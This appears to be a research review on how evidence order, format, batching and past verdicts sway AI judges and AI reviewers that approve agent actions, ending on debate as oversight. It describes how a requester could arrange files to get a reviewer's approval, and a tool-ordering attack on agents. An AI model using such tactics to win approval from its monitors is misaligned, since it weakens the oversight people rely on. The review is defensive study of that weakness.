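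A benchmark can create the same distortion by accident. RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons for testing judges, lists the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score, so Norman and colleagues randomized the positions before using the benchmark.

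## Tests of position, sequence and format within one case

Swapping two answers tests only two positions, but the file for a single case may hold dozens of documents. Whoever organizes the file decides the order of the documents and whether the facts appear as prose, a list or a table. Researchers have usually tested these choices one at a time. Many of their experiments measure whether a language model can find a fact, which is easier to score than how much weight the fact gets in a verdict.

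### The middle of a long text

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models made poorer use of information in the middle of a long input, an effect they called "lost in the middle". According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), they tested models including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 on answering a question from a set of documents and on looking up a value in a long list of labeled entries. Accuracy was highest when the needed item came at the beginning or the end, and it fell by more than 30 percent when the item was in the middle. Similar effects appeared in other early tests. In one described in *TimeStampEval* (2025), Claude 2.1 recalled only 27 percent of the facts hidden in long texts, and did markedly better when the fact was near the top or bottom.

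An organizer could hide an awkward document from such a judge by putting it in the middle. Newer models mostly don't have this weakness on simple lookups. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no sign of it when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions. *TimeStampEval* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 found every hidden fact at any position in a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

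Further training on long texts seems to reduce the trouble models have with facts in the middle of a text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the model Hunyuan-A13B through such training. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had particular trouble with facts placed between 30 and 80 percent of the way through, but this trouble shrank as training continued.

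*LooGLE v2* (2025) tested whether models use the middle of real documents by removing it and then restoring it in steps, keeping the opening and the end throughout. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 16 to 24 as the text grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the model was using some of the middle. The test doesn't show whether a fact there counted for as much as one on the first page.

Good results on lookups rule out one way of hiding evidence, but a judge that can quote any page correctly may still give some pages more weight because of their position. Padding a file is a different tactic from rearranging it, because it changes the file's contents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* placed the source a judge needed among two, five or ten irrelevant documents, and the share of errors that the judge found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

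### Why the ends can count for more

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on other parts of a text, but each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that a token near the beginning therefore has more chances to influence the rest, because more later tokens can draw on it. This advantage doesn't depend on what the text says, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that it grows with the number of layers in the model. Later tokens draw on the first token both directly and through the tokens in between, which have already absorbed some of it.

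Other parts of the design can offset this. Models also receive information about each token's position, which can give nearby tokens more influence, and every layer passes on a copy of its input. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines these effects with one-way attention and finds that they often produce a U-shaped curve, in which tokens at the beginning and end of the input have the most influence. Its predictions closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets.

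Training may matter as much as design. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the U shape is an adaptation to having some tasks that need information from anywhere in a text and others that mainly need the most recent part. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven nouns.

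Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly all of it but tended to start from the beginning. Those trained on the last few nouns did best on the nouns nearest the end. When the researchers trained the models on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything but now started from either end.

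They then gave the whole-list task to two models of other designs. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads text in one direction, strongly favored the beginning. T5, which reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere. They also disrupted "attention sinks", a pattern in which the first few tokens receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. This removed the preference for the beginning and made the models worse at repeating the whole list, but not at recalling the last few nouns.

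The comparison supports the idea that one-way processing produces primacy, though it doesn't isolate the cause, because T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. Lists of nouns are also very different from a contested case. But if the demands of training help create the U shape, different training should weaken it, as it did in Hunyuan-A13B.

In these theories, one-way attention favors evidence at the beginning, while a demand for recent information favors evidence at the end. The balance differs between models, so an organizer would have to measure it to find the best position.

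### One finding in four places

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* measured this in October 2026. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains biological hypotheses, such as a claim that a certain drug makes a gene more active in one line of cancer cells. For each one, a model reads short summaries of related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

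The study reports changes of belief in decibans, a unit for the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

An item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a weight of 10 decibans, and one with a ratio of 4 has a weight of about 6. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their weights in decibans add. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, which raises a probability of 50 percent to about 56 percent.

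For the order test, the researchers placed one strong supporting finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a file of ten items. The other nine items were neutral and stayed in the same order, so a model unaffected by order would give the same probability all four times. The researchers calculated the bias toward first place as the probability when the finding came first minus the average probability for the three later positions. They used 256 files from each of three fields of biology.

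The table gives the results for seven models. Ibis0 is a version of the open model Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. The last column converts each bias into the probability that the model would report with the finding first, if it averaged 50 percent with the finding in later positions.

| Model | Bias toward first place (decibans) | 95% interval | Belief with the finding first |
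|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

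Four of the seven models favored earlier positions (primacy), two slightly favored later ones, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no reliable preference. All the effects were small. If the most biased model's verdict depended on whether its belief was above 50 percent, moving the finding to first place would change the verdict only if the belief had been between about 44 and 50 percent.

These averages could understate how much order matters. The researchers moved one finding among neutral ones, but someone organizing a contested file could move every favorable item toward one end, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up. An average can also hide a U shape. For Ibis0 without written reasoning, the finding had as much influence in last place as in first. An average near zero, like that of GPT-5.6-sol, can hide shifts in both directions. The gatekeepers tested by Bounite and Iklassov often changed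 their decisions when the evidence was reordered. They had to choose between a few answers, so a small shift could be enough to change the decision in a close case.

Position caused little error compared with how the models combined conflicting evidence. When the study paired two equally strong, opposing findings, Qwen3 without reasoning gave the pair a weight that differed by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost 6 in the odds, from the sum of the weights it gave each finding alone. The difference was 1.6 decibans for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6-sol.

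The classifier version of Ibis0, which outputs a number without writing any text, had the most accurate probabilities and the strongest primacy effect of all the models.

### What written reasoning changed

Two pairs of models in the table differ only in whether the model reasoned in writing before answering. Reasoning lowered the bias toward first place by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and by 0.45 in Ibis0. The estimate for Ibis0 is fairly precise, but the interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero.

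The study describes the effect of reasoning as a reduction in bias. This is accurate for Qwen3, where primacy fell from 0.69 to 0.20 decibans. In Ibis0, however, reasoning replaced a primacy of 0.18 decibans with a slightly larger preference for later evidence, at 0.27. Reasoning seems to shift influence toward later evidence, which helps only a judge that had been giving too much weight to earlier evidence.

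*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) placed correct evidence either before or after evidence that contradicted it, and also found that reasoning models were generally less sensitive to order. Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B did notably better when the correct evidence came first, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, was the most stable. But these models differ in many ways besides whether they reason, so the pairs in EDB-Bio are better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

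Training may leave models with some sensitivity to the order of evidence. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), which studied yes-or-no questions with the evidence in up to 16 orders, points out that models learn by reducing their average error in predicting text. A model can therefore do well on average over many orders and still depart from the right answer in any one of them.

### Symptoms and character traits

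*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* reports much larger effects in medical diagnosis, where reordering the findings changed between 29 and 53 percent of final outcomes, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be noise, which *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) removes in its own tests by subtracting the flip rate for identical input. Reordering could also change which findings a model saw, because the models could submit a diagnosis before receiving all of them.

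A narrower comparison avoids most of this by including only cases in which the model continued to a set point in both orders, and so had received the same findings by then. At that point, most models assigned similar probabilities to the possible diagnoses in both orders, but between 6 and 21 percent of their final diagnoses still differed. When a judge may stop early, whoever arranges the evidence partly chooses what the judge sees, even if the complete file stays the same.

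In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch described a person with a list of adjectives, ordered either from favorable to unfavorable or the reverse, and found that the early adjectives shaped people's impressions more. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted this test for three language models, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one list began with the good traits and the other with the bad.

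When GPT-4o had to choose which candidate to interview, it picked the one whose good traits were listed first in 65.5 percent of pairs and the other in 31 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the two equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, pointing out that the two candidates were the same.

Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Higher rating went to | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
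|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate with good traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Candidate with bad traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Neither (equal ratings) | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

When the ratings differed, all three models usually gave the higher rating to the list that ended with the good traits. GPT-4o therefore showed primacy when it compared two candidates and recency when it rated them one at a time. Order also affected Claude, even though it refused to choose between candidates, since its separate ratings differed for more than a fifth of the pairs.

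Only the order of the traits changed, so the test isolates the effect of arrangement. An organizer could use Gemini's result, since listing a candidate's strengths last raised the rating in 59 percent of pairs and lowered it in 1.5 percent. But these models date from 2024, and Hämäläinen told them to reply with only a letter or a number, which prevented any written reasoning. They also saw only six adjectives with no context, so they had little besides order on which to base a judgment.

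### Evidence that arrives in stages

In all of these tests except the diagnosis study, the model received the whole file at once. An AI overseer may instead learn about a case during a conversation. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters as evidence built up over many messages.

In the simplest task, the models were shown 100 flips of a biased coin and estimated the chance that the next flip would be heads. They received either one flip per message or all the flips so far in a single message. The smaller models sometimes gave visibly different estimates under the two methods, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. The flips were in the same order both times, so the task tested the effect of grouping. It didn't isolate that effect, because models that received one flip per message also saw their own earlier replies.

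Another task used 100 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models either read the facts in neutral installments or learned them in conversation with a simulated poster. They gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they learned the facts in conversation, especially early on. Larger models corrected much of this difference as more evidence arrived. By the end, the conversation had made the models less accurate about posters who were at fault and more accurate about those who were not.

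In a similar comparison in medical triage, five of the seven models also did worse after a conversation than after simply reading the facts. Even when the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, these models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower. The two largest models showed no reliable difference.

These shifts are mostly larger than those in EDB-Bio, but they reflect more than arrangement, because the simulated poster and patient also reworded the facts, and the models were answering someone who seemed to have a stake in the verdict. An overseer that questions a system directly may face the same difficulty.

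*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, a study of simulated jurors, is even further from a test of order, because it compared the verdicts of 20 models with and without a statement by the defendant. The severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model, which the study likens to human jurors making up their minds early.

Its design can't support that comparison, because the simulated jurors judged the case once without the statement and once with it, rather than reaching a view and then hearing the statement. The unchanged verdicts show that the statement had little influence, not that it came too late. Some of the changes may also be noise, since adding the statement made Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict milder in 7.4 percent of decisions and harsher in 7.0 percent. A test of early impressions would include the statement in every version and vary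 whether it came before or after the evidence.

### Identical facts in different formats

Research on format began with the wording and layout of prompts. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only superficial features such as spacing, separators and capital letters. Accuracy on the same task could differ by up to 76 percentage points as a result, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). A 2024 study compared plain text with three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format.

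Large swings of this kind don't always mean the model understood the material differently. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, with five ways of requesting the answer. Much of the difference in accuracy came from answers the scoring software could not read. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines AI judges that give inconsistent answers when asked for a rating or a label, and proposes that one part of the model evaluates the material while another turns the evaluation into an answer.

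Whoever runs the judge usually controls the prompt and the form of the answer, while the organizer controls the format of the evidence, which fewer studies have tested. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) presented the data for the same decisions in several formats, including a list, a Markdown table (plain text with columns marked by vertical bars) and JSON, which labels every value. Switching to JSON or to a list changed between 3 and 21 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the task. Those figures count unusable answers as changes, and up to 10 percent of GPT-6 Luna's answers in a JSON format were unusable.

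*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that accuracy typically differed by only 1 to 2 percent between Markdown tables and HTML, the format of web pages. This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both can be right, because individual decisions can change without affecting accuracy, as when one answer becomes correct and another becomes wrong.

### When the file itself changes format

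People often upload evidence as files, which software converts before the model reads them. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial-style AI systems the same content in four file formats. The 48,000 runs included medical and financial decisions. On average, the decision differed between formats in 41 percent of cases.

In one example, two patients had equally urgent conditions. A system built on GPT-4o correctly gave them equal priority when the record was a plain text file. It put one patient first because of their occupations when the same record was a CSV file, which stores data in rows and columns.

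Noise must account for some of the 41 percent, though, because the systems also failed the study's test of consistency across repeated runs in 45 percent of cases on average. The software may also divide or convert the files in different ways, so the model does not necessarily receive the same information from each format. The cause may not matter to the person who uploads the file. If a CSV version reliably led to a better verdict, they could use it without knowing why. The study shows that many decisions changed, but the average doesn't show which format favors which side.

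### Prose against tables

The effect has a consistent direction when two conflicting pieces of evidence differ in format. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 4,000 factual claims, three contradicting claims for each, and a short text supporting every claim. They converted many of these texts into tables, infoboxes like those on Wikipedia, or knowledge graphs, which list facts as linked pairs such as "Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw". They then gave ten models two conflicting pieces of evidence in different formats and asked the question that the claims answered.

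To isolate the effect of format, the researchers randomized the order of the two pieces of evidence and removed any claim that a model could produce from memory in 16 attempts. When a model chose one claim, it tended to favor prose and knowledge graphs over infoboxes and tables. This ranking was similar across subjects and across models from six families. The models mentioned both conflicting claims in only 3 to 24 percent of answers when the formats differed, and considerably more often when both pieces were prose.

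Such a preference is easier to exploit than position bias, whose direction varies from judge to judge. Someone could have weakened an opponent's evidence before these ten models by putting it in a table and leaving their own in prose.

Format may not be the only thing that changed, because a table keeps the facts but drops the sentences that connect and explain them. Checks on a sample found that 98.7 percent of the conversions were factually equivalent to the original, but that doesn't show whether the lost explanations mattered. When the researchers lengthened the structured versions from 4 to 8 to 12 entries, models became more willing to believe them over prose, so some of the advantage of prose may come from containing more detail. The models were also fairly small, with GPT-4o-mini among them, and nobody has shown that the strongest models of late 2026 share this preference for prose.

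Graphs raise a similar problem. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) notes that an earlier study found that accuracy varied widely with how a graph was written out, but that the versions also differed in names and framing. A sentence such as "X and Y are friends" includes the meaning of a link, which a bare list of connections leaves out.

### How to deliver a source to a judge

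The factorial study in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* lets us compare the effect of format with the effect of leaving evidence out. A factorial study tests every combination of several changes to separate the effect of each. This one used 166 answers that AI systems had written from retrieved passages. Human annotators had already marked the errors in these answers. The study varied four things: whether the judge received the question, whether it received the source passages, whether it received a list of what counts as an error, and whether it was a language model or a much simpler program.

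Access to the source raised the share of errors the language model found by 32 percentage points, and the list of requirements removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer. Both changed what the judge received, so neither is an effect of arrangement.

The researchers then gave the judge the same source in several forms:

| What the judge received | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
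|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.4 |
| Most relevant 11 percent | 90.8% | 3.7 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.9 |
| Evidence graph written out as text | 97.9% | about 18 |

Numbering the sentences and requiring citations cut false alarms by about a seventh and barely reduced detection. This improvement was useful but small compared with the 32-point difference made by having the source at all. For this judge and task, an organizer who could withhold the source would influence verdicts far more than one who could only reformat it.

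The evidence graph had a much larger effect, but it changed more than the format of the evidence. A small model that checks whether one statement follows from another had built the graph, marking which source sentences supported or contradicted each claim in the answer. An organizer who supplies such a graph is therefore also giving the judge the model's analysis, however neutral the diagram looks. The small model tends to treat a paraphrase as unsupported, which could explain why the judge raised more than five times as many false alarms.

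The study also tested having the judge restate the source in its own words before judging. This might have helped with long documents, and could in principle have undone the organizer's choice of format. On a set of summaries, accuracy fell from 70.0 to 66.5 percent and false alarms increased, even though the restatements were largely faithful to the source. A judge that restated its grading instructions at similar length did even worse, so the damage may have come from the extra writing before the verdict rather than from how the judge reorganized the evidence.

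## AI reviewers that allow or refuse: order of evidence and earlier cases

AI systems now decide whether other AI systems may act. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a second AI can review the request in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

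The system that needs an AI reviewer's approval may also assemble the file the reviewer reads. Developers can limit this. Anthropic gives the reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tools' output, so the agent can't argue for its actions or arrange documents for the reviewer.

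### 98 proposed actions in several orders

Bounite and Iklassov tested reviewers that receive the whole file. They took their 98 proposals from τ²-bench, a set of test conversations for AI agents. They gave each file to seven models in a standard order, in six to ten random orders, and in the standard order again. The table shows how often a model gave different decisions on the same proposal.

| Reviewer | Orders tried | Decision changed with order | Decision changed on identical input | Changes only between allow and block |
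|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% | 1% | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17% | 0% | 17 of 17 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 26% | 4% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 65% | 0% | 5 of 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 89% | 2% | 70 of 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 90% | 0% | 11 of 88 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 91% | 0% | 10 of 89 |

Noise explains little of this, since the models rarely changed their decisions when given identical input. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on only seven orders, so its decisions had fewer chances to change, but on the same seven orders the other models still changed between 13 and 85 percent of their decisions.

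Gemma, Llama and Mistral mostly switched between allowing an action and asking the user. The three most stable models switched less often, but always between allowing and blocking, which is the most serious kind of change.

Those three models together withheld approval from 19 proposals in the standard order but approved 12 of them in at least one other order. The opposite change was far more common, with 37 proposals allowed in the standard order and refused in another, so a requester who shuffled the file blindly and could submit it only once would probably gain little. Some of the 12 approvals may also have been correct, because the proposals came without right answers and the study could measure only the reviewers' consistency.

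Another experiment in the study found that order had an effect in a consistent direction, though it tested agents rather than reviewers. Agent Security Bench tests whether an attacker can get an agent to call a harmful tool listed with two harmless ones. When Llama-3.1-8B was the agent, changing the random seed that shuffled the list changed 14.2 percent of the 400 outcomes on average. These changes largely canceled out, and the share of successful attacks varied by no more than five percentage points.

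Sorting the list alphabetically instead of in reverse raised the number of successful attacks from 118 to 193. The attack worked only with the alphabetical list in 84 cases and only with the reversed list in 9. The harmful tools had names beginning with a capital letter, which the software sorts ahead of lowercase, so alphabetical order always put them first. Two other agents showed a smaller increase, and the remaining four changed by at most 2.5 points.

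### Why random orders give only a lower limit

A few random orders can't show how much a carefully chosen order could affect a verdict. A file with just eight parts has 40,320 possible orders. If a reviewer would allow an action in 5 percent of them, ten random orders would miss all of those about 60 percent of the time, and the refusal would look stable. Bounite and Iklassov found that Qwen3.8-27B gave different verdicts in 7 percent of comparisons between two random orders, but its verdict changed on 17 percent of proposals when they counted all eleven orders. More orders would presumably have revealed more changes.

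The study's figures are therefore lower limits on how many decisions could change if the evidence were reordered. The study does not test whether a requester could tell which order would change a decision without trying it on the reviewer.

### Decision noninterference

Bounite and Iklassov propose that reviewers and security tests meet a requirement they call decision noninterference. Details that carry no information about the question must not influence the verdict, meaning that the verdict on each case must have the same probability distribution whatever those details are.

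To be unaffected by the order of evidence, a reviewer that always answers identical input the same way must give the same verdict in every order, so a single changed verdict proves that order affects it. A reviewer whose answers vary at random must approve equally often in every order. Passing a test on ten orders does not prove that a reviewer would pass on the rest.

The idea of noninterference comes from computer security, where it means that untrusted input cannot affect a result that others rely on. Bounite and Iklassov treat the order of evidence as untrusted input because the requester chooses it. Beyond order invariance, their requirement covers random seeds and the rules for scoring failed runs. In four of their runs on Agent Security Bench, the server rejected every request before it reached the model, and the benchmark reported that all the attacks had failed.

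### Orders drawn with a secret key

Their remedy takes the choice of order away from the requester. The reviewer's operator generates a secret key, which is a long random number. Software combines the key with the content of each part of the file to produce a random-looking code, then sorts the parts by their codes. Repeating this with different keys puts the same file in several orders. The reviewer judges each ordering separately, and its decision stands only if the answers agree. Otherwise the system refuses the action or sends it to a human.

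If a reviewer always gives the same answer to the same input, the requester's order provably no longer matters. The codes depend only on the keys and the content, so any two submissions of the same parts produce the same set of reordered files. The reviewer therefore gives the same answers for both submissions, which lead to the same decision.

Even if the reviewer's answers vary at random, the submitted order still does not affect the chance of each decision. But a requester might get a different decision by resubmitting, so Bounite and Iklassov advise operators to repeat the first decision. Operators must also keep the same keys, because new keys would give a requester new orders with every attempt. In a live test with Llama-3.1-8B, changing the submitted order changed 41 of 98 decisions when the model judged the files directly and none when it used keyed orders.

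The proof does not guarantee that a different set of keys would lead to the same decision. To measure this, Bounite and Iklassov compared pairs of evaluations that used separate sets of orders, and counted a contradiction when both reached a decision and the decisions differed. These are the percentages of proposals:

| Reviewer | Contradictions with one order | Contradictions when three orders must agree | Undecided when three orders must agree |
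|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26 | 1 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 | 1 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 1 | 57 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39 | 2 | 57 |

The contradictions disappear mainly because the reviewer leaves cases undecided. Suppose half of all orders lead a reviewer to allow an action and half lead it to block the action. If each evaluation uses one order, two evaluations contradict each other half the time. If each uses three orders and decides only when all three answers agree, it allows the action with probability 1/8, blocks it with probability 1/8, and leaves 75 percent of cases undecided. Two evaluations then contradict each other in only 2 × 1/8 × 1/8, or about 3 percent, of cases, although the reviewer's judgment has not improved.

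Each decision also takes three model calls instead of one, and somebody has to deal with the undecided cases. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's breakdown, a reviewer that left 5 to 11 percent undecided would send 36 to 79 to the user instead of 3. The real number might be lower, because everyday requests are probably easier than the test proposals.

People may not examine those requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a company test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, but the AI reviewer's rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

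Operators can reduce the number of undecided cases by accepting two matching answers out of three. With this rule, the three most stable models left at most 1 percent undecided and contradicted themselves on 2 to 5 percent. Sorting every file by a fixed rule requires only one query and prevents the requester from choosing the order. But with a single fixed order, operators can't tell when a decision depends on that order. The decision in the standard order differed from the majority decision across random orders on 2 to 48 percent of proposals, depending on the model. Neither sorting nor keyed orders protects against a requester who can also change the wording.

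### When the judge handles several cases together

Operators can save money by putting several cases in one prompt. The other cases in the prompt then change while the evidence in each case stays the same. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then divided the same items into new random batches.

On two of the tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11 to 22 percent of decisions changed, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than when the researchers only renamed the items' labels or reworded the instruction. Overall agreement with human labels was nearly the same as when the models judged each item alone.

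Putting an item in a new batch changes both the other items around it and the order of the items, but order and position mattered more. The choice of items alone explained only 11 to 22 percent of the differences in the models' underlying scores. When only the order of the other items changed, 10 to 12 percent of decisions changed in most positions. In the first position, where the model had not yet written any verdicts, 4 percent changed.

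Earlier verdicts therefore seemed to account for part of the effect. Xie and Alanwar confirmed this by editing those verdicts. Inserting the verdicts from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions, and inserting that batch's texts changed 9 to 26 percent.

They also show how small influences can change many decisions. Suppose a judge's scores follow a bell curve and it says yes to everything above the middle. If the surrounding cases account for a small share *D* of the variation in scores, new surroundings change a share of decisions equal to about

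√(2*D*) / π.

A share of 1 percent is enough to change 4.5 percent of decisions, and a share of 10 percent changes about 14 percent.

Changes like these help an organizer only if their direction is predictable. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) found a small effect in a consistent direction. Three AI judges each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one prompt each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 percent of those right after an acceptance.

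Up to about half of this gap could arise because a proposal can't follow itself, so the proposals left to follow a good one are slightly worse on average. But Li and Ding's statistical model accounts for each proposal's quality and still shows the same contrast in all three judges. An organizer who could guess which proposals the judge would reject could use this to gain a few percentage points.

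### A history of earlier verdicts

An AI judge that handles many cases in one long conversation builds up a record of its answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how such a record affects twelve models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly mixed.

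Over 84,088 calls, the average shift across the three kinds of history was about 5 percentage points. A model's most common answer changed in 15.3 percent of comparisons. The average shift was about 4 points on questions the model had always answered the same way without a history, and 13.5 points on those where it had been most uncertain.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a move toward "no", but the paper's formula and examples imply the opposite. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment all ten times in a new conversation but accepted it all ten times after a mostly negative history. A one-sided history may not be the cause of the shift, since an evenly mixed history shifted answers by 10 points, compared with 11 after mostly "no" and 5 after mostly "yes".

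Temkit also tested whether the position of the one-sided verdicts matters, by placing five of them at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50. The shift was 36 to 39 points each time, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. But a fully balanced history of the same length shifted the same two small models by 30 and 45 points, so the five one-sided verdicts may have added nothing in any position. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an organizer could gain by reordering earlier cases.

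### Past decisions as precedents

The file a judge reads can also include earlier verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that an earlier score for the same item can anchor the next one. Some systems also look up similar past cases. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 65 refund, warranty and similar requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*.

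With each request, the model saw three past cases that were nearly identical except for a few facts. The researchers varied whether those facts called for approval and, separately, which decision the record showed. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent of the requests. With them, its approval rates were:

| Recorded decision | Facts called for approval | Facts called for denial |
|---|---|---|
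| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions in the earlier cases from deny to approve raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points on average. Stronger complaints in those cases, however, made approval less likely. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek approved the request six times out of six when the earlier complaints were weak, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly sideways, and zero times out of six when they were strong, such as a stay with no running water. The model may have raised its standard after seeing worse problems, or it may have inferred from them what a valid claim requires.

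Choosing past cases or altering their recorded decisions changes what the file contains, so neither counts as arrangement. Altering the recorded decisions had a far larger effect than choosing among accurate records. DeepSeek approved 40.0 percent of requests when they were shown with correctly approved past cases and 32.1 percent when they were shown with correctly denied ones, a difference of only about 8 points.

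Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no reliable tendency to do so. All six approved requests less often, by 13 to 41 percentage points, when the requests appeared alongside unlabeled cases that deserved approval. These effects would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose requests that DeepSeek found borderline.

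Telling DeepSeek to ignore stored decisions and apply only the written criteria reduced the effect of those decisions from 39 to 29 points, so errors in them could still spread to new decisions. When the researchers reversed every stored decision and used a keyword search to choose the past cases, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points toward the wrong decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift.

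## Debate: what its theory assumes and what experiments find

An AI gatekeeper usually receives arguments only from the system seeking approval for its action. Debate adds an opponent that can present the same evidence differently. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Whether an opponent protects the judge from a clever arrangement of the evidence depends on the proposal's assumptions about the judge.

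### The argument, premise by premise

In the original game, the debaters each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly at any earlier point but now has to evaluate only Bob's last reply.

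The argument for debate runs as follows:

1. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. This holds only if the judge rewards an exposed error with a win.
2. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical question. It concerns the judge as much as the debaters, because a refutation that the judge fails to recognize wins nothing.
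3. If both debaters choose their best reply at every step, one short exchange reveals how the whole tree of possible arguments would come out. The judge must therefore treat one demonstrated flaw as decisive, even if the same debater also made a more appealing point.
4. Under these conditions, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.
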